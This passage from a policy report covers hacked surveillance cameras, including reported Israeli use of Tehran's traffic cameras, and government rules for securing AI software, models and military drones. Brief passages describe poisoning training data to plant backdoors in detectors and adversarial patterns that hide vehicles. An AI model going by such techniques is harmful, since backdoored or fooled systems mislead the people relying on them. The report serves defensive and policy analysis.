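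Iran nevertheless kept adding cameras. It has installed tens of thousands in the capital in response to protests, and cameras in the subway use face recognition to identify women not wearing the mandatory headscarf. According to the AP investigation, sanctions make it hard for Iran to buy current equipment, so it often relies on older systems, and pirated copies of Windows are common.

During its 12-day war with Iran in June 2025, Israel reportedly used the cameras to locate a meeting of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, then bombed it and injured President Masoud Pezeshkian. In September, the Iranian politician Mahmoud Nabavian publicly warned that Israel controlled all the cameras at Tehran's intersections. Iran installed more cameras during the protests of December 2025, and Israel accessed the new feeds too, according to an unnamed source in a *Financial Times* article that *Al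 Bayan* published in Arabic (2026).

On 28 February 2026 Israeli jets dropped about 30 bombs on the compound of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, killing him and several senior officials. JNS's *Israel 'hacked' Tehran's traffic cameras to pinpoint Khamenei's location* summarises the first *Financial Times* report on how Israel prepared for the strike. Israeli intelligence had copied video from nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras for years. One camera showed where the bodyguards parked. Software then identified the guards' home addresses, shifts and routes, and whom each one protected.

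These claims differ in how much evidence supports them:

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Hackers got into Tehran's cameras in 2021 and 2022 | The groups themselves, which published footage |
| Israel used cameras to find the June 2025 meeting | Iranian lawmakers and an Israeli documentary |
| Israel had nearly all the traffic cameras for years | Unnamed people who spoke to the *Financial Times* and the AP |
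| One camera showed where people near the compound parked | The same unnamed people |
| Flaws in the camera system helped to locate the dead officials | Alexander Bortnikov, head of Russia's security service, the FSB |

The two news organisations each cite two people, but some of them may be the same. People close to a successful operation also have reason to exaggerate its cleverness, or to credit cameras to protect a human informant. The Israeli prime minister's office did not answer the AP. Bortnikov spoke on the record, but he may have relied on the same press reports. The leaks and Nabavian's warning are stronger evidence of the break-in because they came before the killing.

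The *Financial Times* reports that Israel combined the camera footage with other intelligence, including human sources. According to JNS, the CIA learned that Khamenei would attend a meeting that morning and told the Israelis, who brought the attack forward. Israel may therefore have learned how the compound worked from the cameras and which day to attack from the CIA. It also disrupted parts of about 10 mobile phone towers nearby so that warnings would not get through. Amit Assa, a former officer of Israel's security service Shin Bet, says that seeing a face on a screen also helps commanders decide whether to strike. Nobody has shown publicly that the attack would have failed without the cameras.

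### What AI changes

For a long time, spies could steal surveillance video but could not use much of it. An intruder who copies the feeds of 1,000 cameras gets 24,000 hours of video a day, and watching it all once would take 3,000 analysts working eight-hour shifts.

Older programs offered only a few dozen preset searches, such as for number plates, faces or types of vehicle. Newer ones accept a description in ordinary words. Typically, a model converts each short clip and the typed description into lists of numbers that represent their content, and the program returns the clips whose numbers are closest to the description's. The *Financial Times* gives examples such as two men handing over a bag, someone who changes clothes several times in a day, or a car that keeps passing the same spot. The earliest working version the newspaper found dates from about 2023.

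Once the software has found a person, it can search months of other footage for him and build up what intelligence officers call a pattern of life. Its mistakes matter less here than when police rely on it to stop a driver. If a program recognises a bodyguard's car only 60% of the time and he drives to work on 20 days, it will still find him on about 12, which is enough to learn his hours and route. An analyst can look at the clips and discard the false matches.

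404 Media reports that police can search many hundreds of Flock cameras at once by typing a description, such as a person in an orange vest and a construction hat. An attacker who logged in with the account of an officer who had this feature could do the same, so he may not need his own software.

### Cameras in other wars

Some military uses of hacked cameras don't require AI. For example, a person could monitor army patrols through a few well-placed cameras. According to Israeli media reports cited by the AP, Hamas hacked cameras in southern Israel before its attack of 7 October 2023 and used them to watch army patrols.

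Iran has used Israeli cameras in the same way. Yossi Karadi, head of Israel's National Cyber Directorate, said that Iranian operatives accessed a street camera overlooking the Weizmann Institute of Science shortly before an Iranian missile hit the institute in June 2025. Because the institute's address is public, the camera would have been more useful for seeing where the missile landed than for finding the target. Karadi also said that Iran had used parking and road cameras to follow prominent Israelis. Sources told the *Financial Times* that Iran's camera hacks had been of limited use because it couldn't analyse so much video. That would make it harder to follow people across a city, but not to check the damage at one site.

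In 2023 a Ukrainian official said that Russia had tried to hijack cameras near the targets of its missiles. The AP also reports Russian hacks of cameras in Kyiv in 2024 and at border crossings in 2025. Ukraine also hacks Russian cameras. An independent Ukrainian hacker told the *Financial Times* that people regularly break into Moscow's cameras, even around the Kremlin, but would not say whether Ukraine can analyse the video on a large scale.

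Khamenei's death alarmed the Russian security services. The *Financial Times* reported in June 2026 that they had shut down parts of a camera system that protects President Putin and his closest aides. NEWSru.co.il's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of the report, describes this system as separate from the 300,000 cameras that watch Moscow. Engineers checked the protective system for exposure to the internet before reconnecting it. The report relies on unnamed sources, and Putin's spokesman did not comment. Bortnikov's public warning that the Iranian killings were a danger sign makes the report more believable.

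### Faces that nobody can reissue

Most thefts of surveillance data kill nobody, but some can do longer-lasting harm than a stolen password because a face is harder to change. In 2019 hackers broke into Perceptics, an American maker of plate readers, and took about 184,000 images of travellers from a US government trial of face recognition at the border. At least 19 of the images appeared on the dark web. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found in 2020 that the company had copied the pictures to its own network without permission.

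A face-recognition program turns each photograph into a template, a list of numbers it can compare with others. If thieves take only the templates, the operator can switch to a new model that produces different numbers, and the stolen ones will no longer match. This doesn't help if thieves take the photographs, which they can run through any model. The victims can't change their faces as they would a password. A stolen photograph could help someone find the person in other footage, or fool a weak system that accepts a face as a login.

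Many people's photographs are already online, so stealing them from a surveillance database does less additional harm. The other information in the database is often more dangerous, because it connects a face to a name, a place and a time.

### Cameras that attack other computers

A hacked camera is also a small computer with an internet connection. Mirai, malware that appeared in 2016, scanned the internet for cameras, video recorders and home routers and tried about 60 common factory usernames and passwords on each. The infected devices formed a botnet, a group of hijacked machines that one operator commands. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017) estimated that the botnet peaked at 600,000 devices.

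On 21 October 2016, devices infected with Mirai flooded Dyn, a company that handled DNS lookups for many large websites, with more traffic than it could process. Twitter, Netflix and other sites became unreachable for many people for hours. Owners of infected cameras had little reason to notice, because their cameras still worked. Restarting a device removed Mirai, but another infected machine could find it and infect it again within minutes if the password was still the same. Some owners couldn't change the password, because the maker had written it into the firmware.

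### Altered records and false alarms

Changing a surveillance record can do more harm than reading it, because police and courts act on the record. In 2018 the security researcher Josh Mitchell, working on his own equipment, showed that he could download video from several makers' police body cameras, edit it and put it back without leaving a sign of the change. Well-documented cases of outsiders altering a working police system are hard to find, either because such attacks are rare or because they go unnoticed.

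Errors by license plate readers show what a false entry on a police alert list could do. Engadget reports that police stopped Colorado drivers because a camera had confused a zero with the letter O. Officers kept receiving alerts about one of them, and police said they couldn't take him off the list. An attacker who could edit such a list could get someone stopped by adding their plate, or avoid alerts about a car by deleting its plate.

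An intruder can sometimes disrupt a face-recognition system by changing one number, the similarity threshold. The system compares each passing face with those of wanted people and raises an alarm if the similarity exceeds this threshold. Suppose a city scans a million faces a day for one wanted man. If the false-match rate, the chance of wrongly matching two different people, is 1 in 1,000,000, the city can expect one false alarm a day. If an intruder lowers the threshold so that the rate rises to 1 in 10,000, the city can expect 100.

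If the man walks past once and the system recognises him, police have two alarms to check on the strict setting and 101 on the loose one. At 10 minutes each, the work grows from 20 minutes to almost 17 hours, and officers will probably start ignoring the alarms. A list of 1,000 wanted faces would produce about 1,000 false alarms a day on the strict setting and 100,000 on the loose one. These are averages, and a commuter who resembles the wanted man might set off the alarm every morning.

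Tightening the threshold would be harder to detect. The system would miss the wanted man, and operators could mistake the lack of alarms for a quiet day. They could catch this by adding a volunteer's face to the list and having the volunteer walk past a camera every morning. If the volunteer stopped setting off the alarm, the operators would know to check the threshold.

### Do larger networks endanger the people who build them?

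Conor Healy, research director of the surveillance publication IPVM, told the AP that the cameras authoritarian states install to secure their rule may make it easier for enemies to find their leaders. A security official from a country in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes the United States and Britain, told the *Financial Times* that because those states install the cameras themselves, his side only has to find a security hole.

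The strength of the argument depends on how widely a network shares access. Suppose ten cities have 1,000 cameras and 100 officers each, and each officer has a 1% chance a year of losing a password to a thief who uses it. Thieves will get ten passwords a year on average. If each city keeps its cameras separate, those passwords open 10,000 cameras, counting a camera again each time a thief reaches it. If every officer can search all ten cities, they open 100,000, ten times as many, with the same number of cameras installed.

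Sharing is also a large part of why these networks are useful to police. Fortune reports that police used Flock to track a shooting suspect's car and found him at a storage unit in New Hampshire less than a week after the attack. Police searching only one city's cameras would have lost track of him at the city boundary. Engadget credits Flock with helping to solve at least one murder and break up a group of thieves who smashed car windows.

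According to Engadget, there is little evidence that Flock's cameras reduce crime. The evidence for older video cameras is somewhat better. Piza, Welsh and colleagues (2019) reviewed 40 years of research on ordinary camera surveillance and found about 13% less crime in places with cameras than in comparable places without them. The effect was clearest in car parks, and they found no significant effect on violent crime. Those studies mostly concern cameras that people watched, so they don't show whether a national plate database prevents crime.

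Good evidence shows that surveillance cameras can endanger the governments that install them if those governments have a capable foreign enemy, although the Khamenei story depends on unnamed sources. Such an enemy can stay inside a network for years, analyse what it finds and use it to attack from the air. A typical American city council faces no such threat. Its cameras mostly endanger the people they record, such as the Florida officer's wife or soldiers driving to a base, who have little say in how many agencies can search for them.

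A city can reduce the danger and keep most of the benefit by limiting routine searches to local cameras and requiring a second person to approve wider ones, though approval might delay an urgent search by a few minutes. Deleting pictures sooner reduces what a thief can take in a single break-in, but it does little against an intruder who stays and makes his own copies, as Israel reportedly did in Tehran.

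## What must government policy cover to protect AI software and models?

A company that buys an AI system depends on packages, data and weights that it can't realistically inspect. Governments can use laws, purchasing conditions and advice to influence the people who make those parts. By late 2026 they had written much advice and a few binding rules, mostly about software in general rather than learned models.

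### Secure design and safe defaults

Langflow let strangers run code without logging in, and some ComfyUI users accidentally opened their installations to the public. Makers can prevent both problems by shipping products with public access turned off, so that users have to turn it on deliberately.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers most connected hardware and software sold in the EU, wherever the seller is based. According to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the full product rules apply from December 2027, and manufacturers remain responsible for handling flaws throughout a product's working life. The rules require secure default settings and protection against unauthorised access, and they ban the sale of products with known exploitable flaws.

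The CRA exempts open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, so it might not apply to a project like SGLang. But a company that sells a product containing SGLang is responsible for the whole product. In November 2025, SGLang's fixes for the copied pickle flaw were still incomplete. Under the CRA, the company would have to repair or replace the flawed code before selling a product in which attackers could exploit it.

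The United States has no general law of this kind and relies more on advice. NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), written by seven agencies from five countries, including CISA, is for organisations that run somebody else's AI system on their own computers. It recommends authentication on exposed interfaces, firewalls that admit only approved connections, and an isolated area where staff inspect a downloaded model before using it. Authentication or a strict firewall would have kept strangers out of the ZeroMQ connections that Oligo found open. Isolation would have limited the damage from a malicious model file. The advice is voluntary and doesn't cover customers who only use an AI service that another company runs.

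The British government published a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025, with 13 principles that run from design to the disposal of old models and data. ETSI, a European standards body, has since turned the code into a European Standard, EN 304 223. The standard is also voluntary, but a buyer can require it in a contract and hire an auditor to check compliance, which is hard to do with general advice.

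American federal agencies must already apply security controls from NIST's main catalogue. In August 2025 NIST proposed "overlays" that adapt those controls to AI systems, an approach that could bind agencies without a new law. That December it published a preliminary draft of a profile applying its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. Both are voluntary for companies.

### An inventory of components, models and data

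When Google patched libwebp in 2023, the owner of an AI server had to know that the Python package Pillow contained its own copy. The owner could look this up in a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a product's components. In *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), CISA and its partner agencies ask for SBOMs to list indirect dependencies as well as direct ones. If a faulty component isn't on the list, the owner should be able to conclude that the flaw doesn't affect them.

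The document adds no fields for AI systems, and it lets authors leave out files that aren't code. A safetensors file contains no code, so a drone company could list every package used with its vehicle detector, omit the detector itself, and arguably still follow the guidance. Configuration files are also optional, although Arif, Lou and Zheng showed that altering them can be enough to change a system's output.

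The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) filled part of this gap in May with a list designed for AI. Its seven groups of entries include one for models and one for datasets. The model entries cover the producer, known weaknesses, a hash of the weights file, and any earlier model that the developers trained further. A company could use that last entry to find out whether its model descends from one of the 16,977 that a scanner had flagged on Hugging Face. The working group also wants authors to record when one piece of software largely derives from another. An SGLang owner might then have learned that a flaw in vLLM also affected SGLang, though somebody would have had to record the copied file by hand.

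The G7 list is voluntary. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) contrasts it with parallel duties in the EU AI Act that will be binding once they take effect. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) does require manufacturers to draw up a software bill of materials (SBOM), but it only has to cover top-level dependencies. Such a list would omit more than half of the 11,508 packages in the stack that Cesarano and Monperrus mapped.

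The NSA (2025) and partner agencies released separate guidance on training data in May 2025. ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security* (2025) lists its ten practices, which include checking that sources are reliable and using digital signatures to authenticate changes to data. If the smuggler in the earlier example worked for the labelling firm, signatures wouldn't have stopped him, because the firm would have signed his false labels, but checks on sources might have. CPO Magazine calls some of the recommendations sound in theory but impractical for large models. That is a serious objection, because Souly, Rando and colleagues found that a few hundred poisoned documents can plant a backdoor, and a developer who collects text from millions of websites can't check them all.

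Inventories also help attackers. In his Belfer Center report, Comiter argues that owners of critical AI systems should by default not share their data, because someone who has the dataset can build a copy of the model and design attacks on it. CISA's guidance allows a partial compromise, in which authors may withhold information if they mark the omission and may restrict who receives the list. Customers and regulators could then see the dataset entries while the public sees only the software entries. But a researcher who finds poisoned pictures in a public collection would not know whom to warn.

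A software inventory would have let the owners of affected servers find out quickly that they had installed a malicious LiteLLM release, though it wouldn't have stopped the releases. PyPI blocked them after about two and a half hours.

### Testing against deceptive input

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is the EU's main binding rule on weaknesses that arise from how AI systems learn. It requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against attempts to alter their behaviour. Providers must take measures, where appropriate, against poisoned data, poisoned pre-trained models and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

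The rule doesn't apply yet. National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for stand-alone systems, including those in law enforcement and critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Systems already on the market have a grace period, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. So none of the patterns that researchers demonstrated in 2025 and 2026 defeated a product that had to comply with Article 15.

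Even when it applies, Article 15 sets no pass mark. Swearingen designed his best pattern against a real camera's detector with full knowledge of its weights. A regulator would have to decide whether such an attacker is realistic and how many misses are acceptable. If the limit were 10%, 240 tests would give a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, enough to distinguish a detector that misses 10% of the time from one that misses 20%. But the result holds only for the patterns the tester tried, and an attacker can design a new one after the system is certified.

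NIST's taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues gives testers a common vocabulary but imposes no duties. CSET's reprinted article describes GARD, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, which was building a testbed to measure how well AI systems withstand realistic attacks. Rules could require makers to publish the conditions of each test, such as distance, light and what the attacker knew, and to repeat the test whenever they change the model. The NSA and its partners already advise organisations to evaluate a new version fully before deploying it.

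Tests of this kind wouldn't reliably find the smuggler's backdoor, since the tester would have to guess the orange square.

### Disclosure of flaws in models

The usual procedure for reporting a flaw works for some AI systems. Microsoft could assign an identifier to the 2025 Copilot flaw and fix it because it ran the service. The procedure is harder to apply to a pattern that hides trucks from an open-source detector.

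If a researcher finds such a pattern for YOLO11, she can tell its maker, but 100 other models derive directly from it, and their developers may never hear of the problem. Warnings on web pages don't reach enough people either. Nguyen and colleagues found one flagged model in hundreds of code repositories. Disclosure for models therefore needs to include automatic warnings to everyone who uses or builds on them, as some tools already provide for ordinary software packages. The G7's entry for a model's ancestry could supply the links needed to send these warnings.

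The CRA requires manufacturers to have a policy for receiving reports of flaws, and the British code asks developers of AI systems for one too. It is less clear which weaknesses that a model learns in training count as flaws. Freshfields, a law firm, explains that the CRA treats a flaw as actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor used it in a system without the owner's permission. A driver who fools a plate reader by fitting a printed rim around his number plate might meet that definition. If so, the plate reader's maker could have to report the attack to the authorities. If not, the reporting duty does not cover the attacks most specific to AI. Regulators should say whether they will count such attacks.

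CISA's recommendations to federal agencies on open-source software also cover open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, according to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software* (2026). Paubox's *CISA releases open source security guidance for federal agencies* explains that CISA tells agencies to evaluate these models differently from open-source code, because their licences don't require the openness needed to assess whether they are trustworthy. Outsiders can show that such a model fails, but without the training data they often can't tell whether the cause is an accident or sabotage.

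Researchers usually withhold details of a software flaw until the maker has a patch. If retraining a model takes months and works only partly, publishing a working attack pattern may help attackers more than defenders. A sensible rule would let researchers publish the type of weakness, the test conditions and the failure rate, but require them to share the attack pattern only with affected makers.

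### Fast patching

The United States has set deadlines for its civilian agencies to fix software flaws. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a compulsory directive, ranks flaws by the four factors described in the first section, such as whether the machine is exposed. The deadlines range from 3 to 60 days, according to Inside Government Contracts' *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* (2026), and agencies can leave the least urgent flaws until the next major upgrade. According to the security company Tenable, agencies have three days to fix a flaw in CISA's catalogue that gives an attacker total control, and must also check whether intruders are already inside. That check addresses the problem at Ivanti's customers, where patching didn't remove the intruders.

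In September 2026, eSecurity Planet reported a three-day deadline for fixing a flaw in the workflow tool Kestra that let attackers run commands, and a two-week deadline for fixing a flaw that made LiteLLM accept made-up tokens. Agencies have until 7 December to start following the directive's own timetable.

The three-day deadlines, counted from the catalogue entries, would have fallen on 28 March for Langflow and 11 May for LiteLLM, 10 and 15 days after the first attacks Sysdig recorded. Counting from the first public notice would help only sometimes. The Langflow deadline would still have fallen 52 hours after the first attack. The LiteLLM deadline would have fallen 55 hours before the first attack if counted from the maintainers' notice, but 36 hours after it if counted from the entry in GitHub's global database.

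Shorter deadlines may not be feasible, since organisations take a median of about 20 days to install a patch, according to figures cited by Sysdig. An agency can gain time by taking a machine off the internet, which the directive allows. Most AI gateways and inference servers serve an organisation's own staff and programs, so they rarely need to be open to everyone. Taking these machines off the internet would probably prevent more attacks than patching them faster.

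The directive doesn't bind contractors directly. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, has therefore ordered providers to adopt matching rules by 7 December 2026.

### Incident reporting

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws and severe security incidents in products on the EU market, according to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026). ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs the reporting platform. Each report goes to ENISA and a national response team at the same time, according to ComplexDiscovery. The first warning is due within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72, according to itcko's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Organisations that support open-source projects will have to start reporting later.

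The attack on Quantum Systems came about six weeks after the duty began. The CRA treats an incident as severe if it could put malicious code into a product or a user's systems, and a false QBase update on customers' servers seems to meet that definition. An exemption for purely military products may apply. It is unclear from public accounts whether the company filed a report under the CRA.

Reporting helps more with flaws that stay open for weeks than with attacks that last a few hours, which reports can't stop. It would also give governments a better count of attacks than they have now. But knowing about an attack doesn't guarantee that others will protect themselves. The LiteLLM attack became public on the day it happened, and a malicious version of telnyx still appeared three days later.

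In 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the law, dozens of security specialists signed an open letter objecting to the 24-hour rule. They feared that a government database of unpatched flaws would attract spies, and that agencies might use the flaws themselves. The risk is real, though a report need not include a working exploit.

### Liability

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Anyone injured by a defective product can claim compensation without proving negligence, and a missing security update can count as a defect. The directive covers individuals' injuries, property damage and lost data, so a company whose keys were stolen through LiteLLM could not use it. It also exempts free software that is not supplied commercially.

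In the United States, software licences usually disclaim responsibility for losses. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company with poor security, as it did against Verkada, but it usually does so after the harm has occurred.

The case for liability is that those who could prevent an attack often don't bear its cost. Suppose a safer release process costs a software maker $50,000 a year and removes a 2% annual chance of a malicious update that would cost customers $10 million. The process saves customers $200,000 a year on average, but a maker who owes them nothing has little financial reason to pay for it. A volunteer project, however, has no money for the process or for damages, and might stop publishing if held liable. Liability therefore works best when it falls on companies that sell products built from free components. Customers should bear some of it too, since those who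 had pinned an exact version of LiteLLM before the attack were safe.

### Three proposals and their critics

Comiter's 2019 report proposes "AI security compliance" programmes, modelled on the rules that protect payment cards. An organisation would first assess whether AI suits the task, given the damage an attack could do and the alternatives available. It would then protect its data and models, prepare a response plan, and map which of its systems share a dataset or model, so that it would know at once what else a compromise affects. The G7 list could provide much of the information for that map. Comiter would make compliance mandatory for government, its suppliers and high-risk private uses, and optional elsewhere. After an attack, regulators would be more lenient with an organisation that had made an honest effort to comply.

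He lists several objections to his own model. Auditors who check AI for fairness want open data and models, which help attackers, so he suggests that a trusted third party do the audits. Firms differ widely, the technology changes quickly, and companies will argue that their own products aren't high-risk. Leniency for organisations that did the paperwork could also reward false confidence, a weakness his list omits. The American retailer Target passed a payment-card assessment in September 2013, weeks before thieves began to steal about 40 million card numbers from it.

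In a 2021 working paper, Andrew Grotto and James Dempsey of Stanford proposed a less drastic approach, in which governments would extend existing programmes for disclosing and managing software flaws to AI and include security in any new AI rules. Dempsey's announcement, excerpted in OODA Loop's *Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes a national commission's finding that firms and researchers had already documented attacks on AI systems. This approach needs no new regulator and uses procedures that security teams already know, but those procedures assume that somebody can issue a patch.

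In a 2022 CSET paper on how vulnerability disclosure must adapt to AI, Andrew Lohn and Wyatt Hoffman argued that a repair to a learned model may lower its accuracy, may not last against new attacks, and may suit some users better than others. Users would therefore have to weigh whether to install each fix. But many organisations are slow to install even ordinary patches, which rarely require such a choice.

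The proposals overlap more than they conflict. Dempsey and Lohn later wrote a joint report with others, and Comiter's compliance programme could include a disclosure policy.

### Binding rules or voluntary standards

The main texts differ greatly in what happens to those who ignore them.

| Text | Who has to follow it | Consequence of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| CISA's patching directive | US civilian federal agencies | No penalty for late fixes under the 2021 version |
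| FedRAMP's patching rules | Cloud services with federal certification | Loss of certification after 7 March 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of connected products sold in the EU | Fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems in the EU | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Joint agency guidance, G7 list, British code, ETSI standard, NIST taxonomy | Nobody, unless a contract or law adopts it | None |

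Mandatory patching deadlines seem to work even without fines. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that CISA's 2021 directive didn't penalise agencies that missed deadlines. CISA nevertheless reported in 2023 that agencies fixed catalogued flaws nine days faster on average than other organisations, and 36 days faster on internet-facing machines. Part of the difference may come from publicity, since flaws under attack also make the news. FedRAMP had planned to make its patching rules mandatory in June 2027, but brought the date forward by about six months because of CISA's new directive.

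Nobody yet knows how to test a detector against every pattern, and a law could lock in a poor test for years. It therefore makes sense to leave the details of such tests to standards bodies, which can revise them. This argument for voluntary standards is weak for authentication, safe defaults and inventories, because engineers have long agreed on those and the same failures keep recurring.

### Whether ordinary cyber law is enough

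Ordinary law covers most attacks on AI software. Most of the security problems that Nguyen and colleagues classified had nothing to do with machine learning. If the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) applied fully to every maker, it would deal with the flaws in Langflow, LiteLLM and the servers affected by ShadowMQ without any rules specific to AI.

Comiter argues that existing policy can't handle the rest, because an attacker may not need access to the target's computers. Hacking laws mostly punish unauthorised access, and someone who paints a square on his own truck to fool a detector hasn't accessed anything. In a 2023 report from a workshop organised by CSET and Stanford, Dempsey, Lohn and others nevertheless saw no need at that time to change those laws for AI. They were probably right, because a ban on deceptive patterns would also catch researchers and protesters, and Comiter notes that such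 attacks can protect people from oppressive governments. It would be better to require organisations that rely on detectors to test them and plan for their failures.

### Who can patch a flaw learned from data

A software maker can usually write one patch for everybody, but several parties each control part of the repair to the drone company's detector. The curator of the public collection can delete the pictures with orange squares, but can't recall copies already downloaded. The maker of the pre-trained model can retrain it, but that doesn't change the models customers have derived from it. The drone company can retrain its own detector. The operator can only change how it uses the drone, for instance by adding a thermal camera or having someone watch the video.

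Customers may also disagree about whether a repair is an improvement. Suppose 1,000 trucks pass a drone each day, and five of them carry a pattern that hides them from its detector. The original detector misses 5% of ordinary trucks and all five patterned ones, 55 in total. The repaired version misses 10% of ordinary trucks and only one of the patterned ones, about 101 in total. A city that counts traffic should keep the original, while a border force looking for smugglers should install the repair. A rule that forced every customer to install it would make the city's counts worse.

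The AI Act places most duties on the provider, the company that sells the system under its own name. Here that is the drone company, if its product counts as high-risk. This is reasonable because the company can test the whole system and knows its customers. But the company needs information that only others have, such as who labelled the pictures. The act requires component suppliers to share necessary information with the provider under a written agreement, but it exempts most free open-source tools. If the curator of a free collection kept no record of who supplied each picture, the drone company would have to inspect the pictures itself or train on a different collection. In the meantime, its customers would have to keep using the faulty detector or ground their drones.

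## What must government policy cover to protect drones and surveillance networks?

The EU rules described in the previous section mostly leave out military machines, which could do the most damage if somebody hacked them.

### Military products in EU law

Article 2 of the European Union's AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 15's requirement to resist poisoned data and deceptive inputs therefore does not apply to the maker of a purely military target detector. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (2024) similarly exempts products developed or modified exclusively for those purposes.

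The word "exclusively" limits both exemptions. A camera drone that an army buys off the shelf is still a civil product, and its maker must give the army the same security updates as any other customer. A version built specially for the army is exempt, even if it shares nearly all its code with the civil version. The maker would presumably fix a shared flaw in both, but the act requires a fix only for the civil one.

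The AI Act covers police cameras because its national security exemption doesn't extend to law enforcement. The line between the two is hard to draw, however, according to the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog. If a city's cameras look for a terrorism suspect in the morning and a shoplifter in the afternoon, the second use should bring the system under the act. An intelligence service's own copy of the same software is probably exempt.

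*Recital 24* of the AI Act calls public international law the more appropriate framework for military uses of AI. That law limits whom an army may attack but has no rules on passwords or software updates, so the buyer has to set them. *Article 5* (2024) of the Cyber Resilience Act lets EU member states require extra security when they buy products for defence.

This arrangement is reasonable because governments don't want to send details of flaws in their weapons to a shared European platform, and a defence ministry has experts and bargaining power that a shopkeeper lacks. But it works only if ministries use that power, and the best public evidence on whether they do comes from the United States.

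### What happened when testers attacked American weapons

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reviewed tests in which Pentagon teams simulated cyber-attacks on major weapons under development. The teams took control relatively easily and mostly went unnoticed. In one test, two people gained access in an hour and full control in a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. When testers rebooted one system, its operators didn't suspect an attack because the system often crashed.

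At least one weapon did better, keeping out remote intruders though not insiders, according to Lygaas, a journalist at CyberScoop. Some officials dismissed the worst results as unrealistic, and they may have been right where testers started with access an enemy would lack. But the testers had only days or weeks, while an enemy may have years. GAO therefore thought the Pentagon knew of only a fraction of the flaws. According to Axios' *Report finds cyber vulnerabilities in U.S. military weapons systems* (2018), GAO concluded that the Pentagon probably had a whole generation of weapons designed without enough attention to cybersecurity.

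A 2021 follow-up found that three of five weapon programme contracts had no cybersecurity requirements when the Pentagon awarded them. Contractors generally build what the contract specifies, and adding security to a finished design costs more than including it from the start.

For its October 2026 review, GAO asked the officials in charge of 10 military AI projects, out of more than 300, about the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of them didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Without monitoring, an army may not notice that someone has tampered with a target detector. The office that teaches the principles had filled three of its 10 posts. The sample was small, the officials were describing their own work, and some projects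 were at an early stage. The two later reviews didn't repeat the hacking tests, so they don't show whether testers would still get in so easily.

### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, sets American policy for weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves, and for less independent ones. Several of its requirements bear on hacking:

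- Testers must check that the weapon works against an enemy who adapts and takes realistic countermeasures.
- The hardware and software must have suitable protection against tampering and cyber-attack.
- Any AI must resist adversarial inputs and spoofing.
- Operators must have clear procedures for switching functions off.
- A weapon that can't finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop or ask the operator.

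The last requirement could reduce the damage from a hijacked weapon if the maker keeps those limits on a different computer from the target detector.

The Federation of American Scientists noted that the first version of the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012, already listed enemy cyber-attacks and infiltration of the supply chain among the causes of failure.

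Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms or the countermeasures it is likely to face differ substantially from those already reviewed. The Pentagon has wide discretion over what counts as a substantial difference. A drone maker that changes its software every few weeks to get around new jamming could hardly wait for two rounds of approval each time.

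The directive doesn't cover unarmed aircraft, so it would exclude an American reconnaissance drone similar to the German army's Vector. False pictures from such a drone could send artillery fire to the wrong place. General Pentagon cybersecurity rules still apply to the drone.

Officials can also waive the approvals for an urgent military need, as Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI. The text may soon change. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, a presidential memorandum dated 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, by early September, and then review it every year. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published an update.

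### The defence act for 2026

The annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026 became law on 18 December 2025, and two of its sections deal directly with attacks on AI. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) requires a security policy for all the Pentagon's AI. The policy must address most of the attacks described in earlier sections of this report, including malicious model files, tampering with models, hidden instructions and supply-chain attacks. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) extends security requirements to companies that develop, run, store or host AI for the Pentagon, covering model weights, training data and the software used to test models. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes another section, which protects the Pentagon's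 testing teams.

| Section | What the Pentagon must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1061 | Tell Congress when it waives Directive 3000.09, and why | 30 days after each waiver |
| 1507 | Keep certain cyber testing teams unless it gives Congress a formal justification | None |
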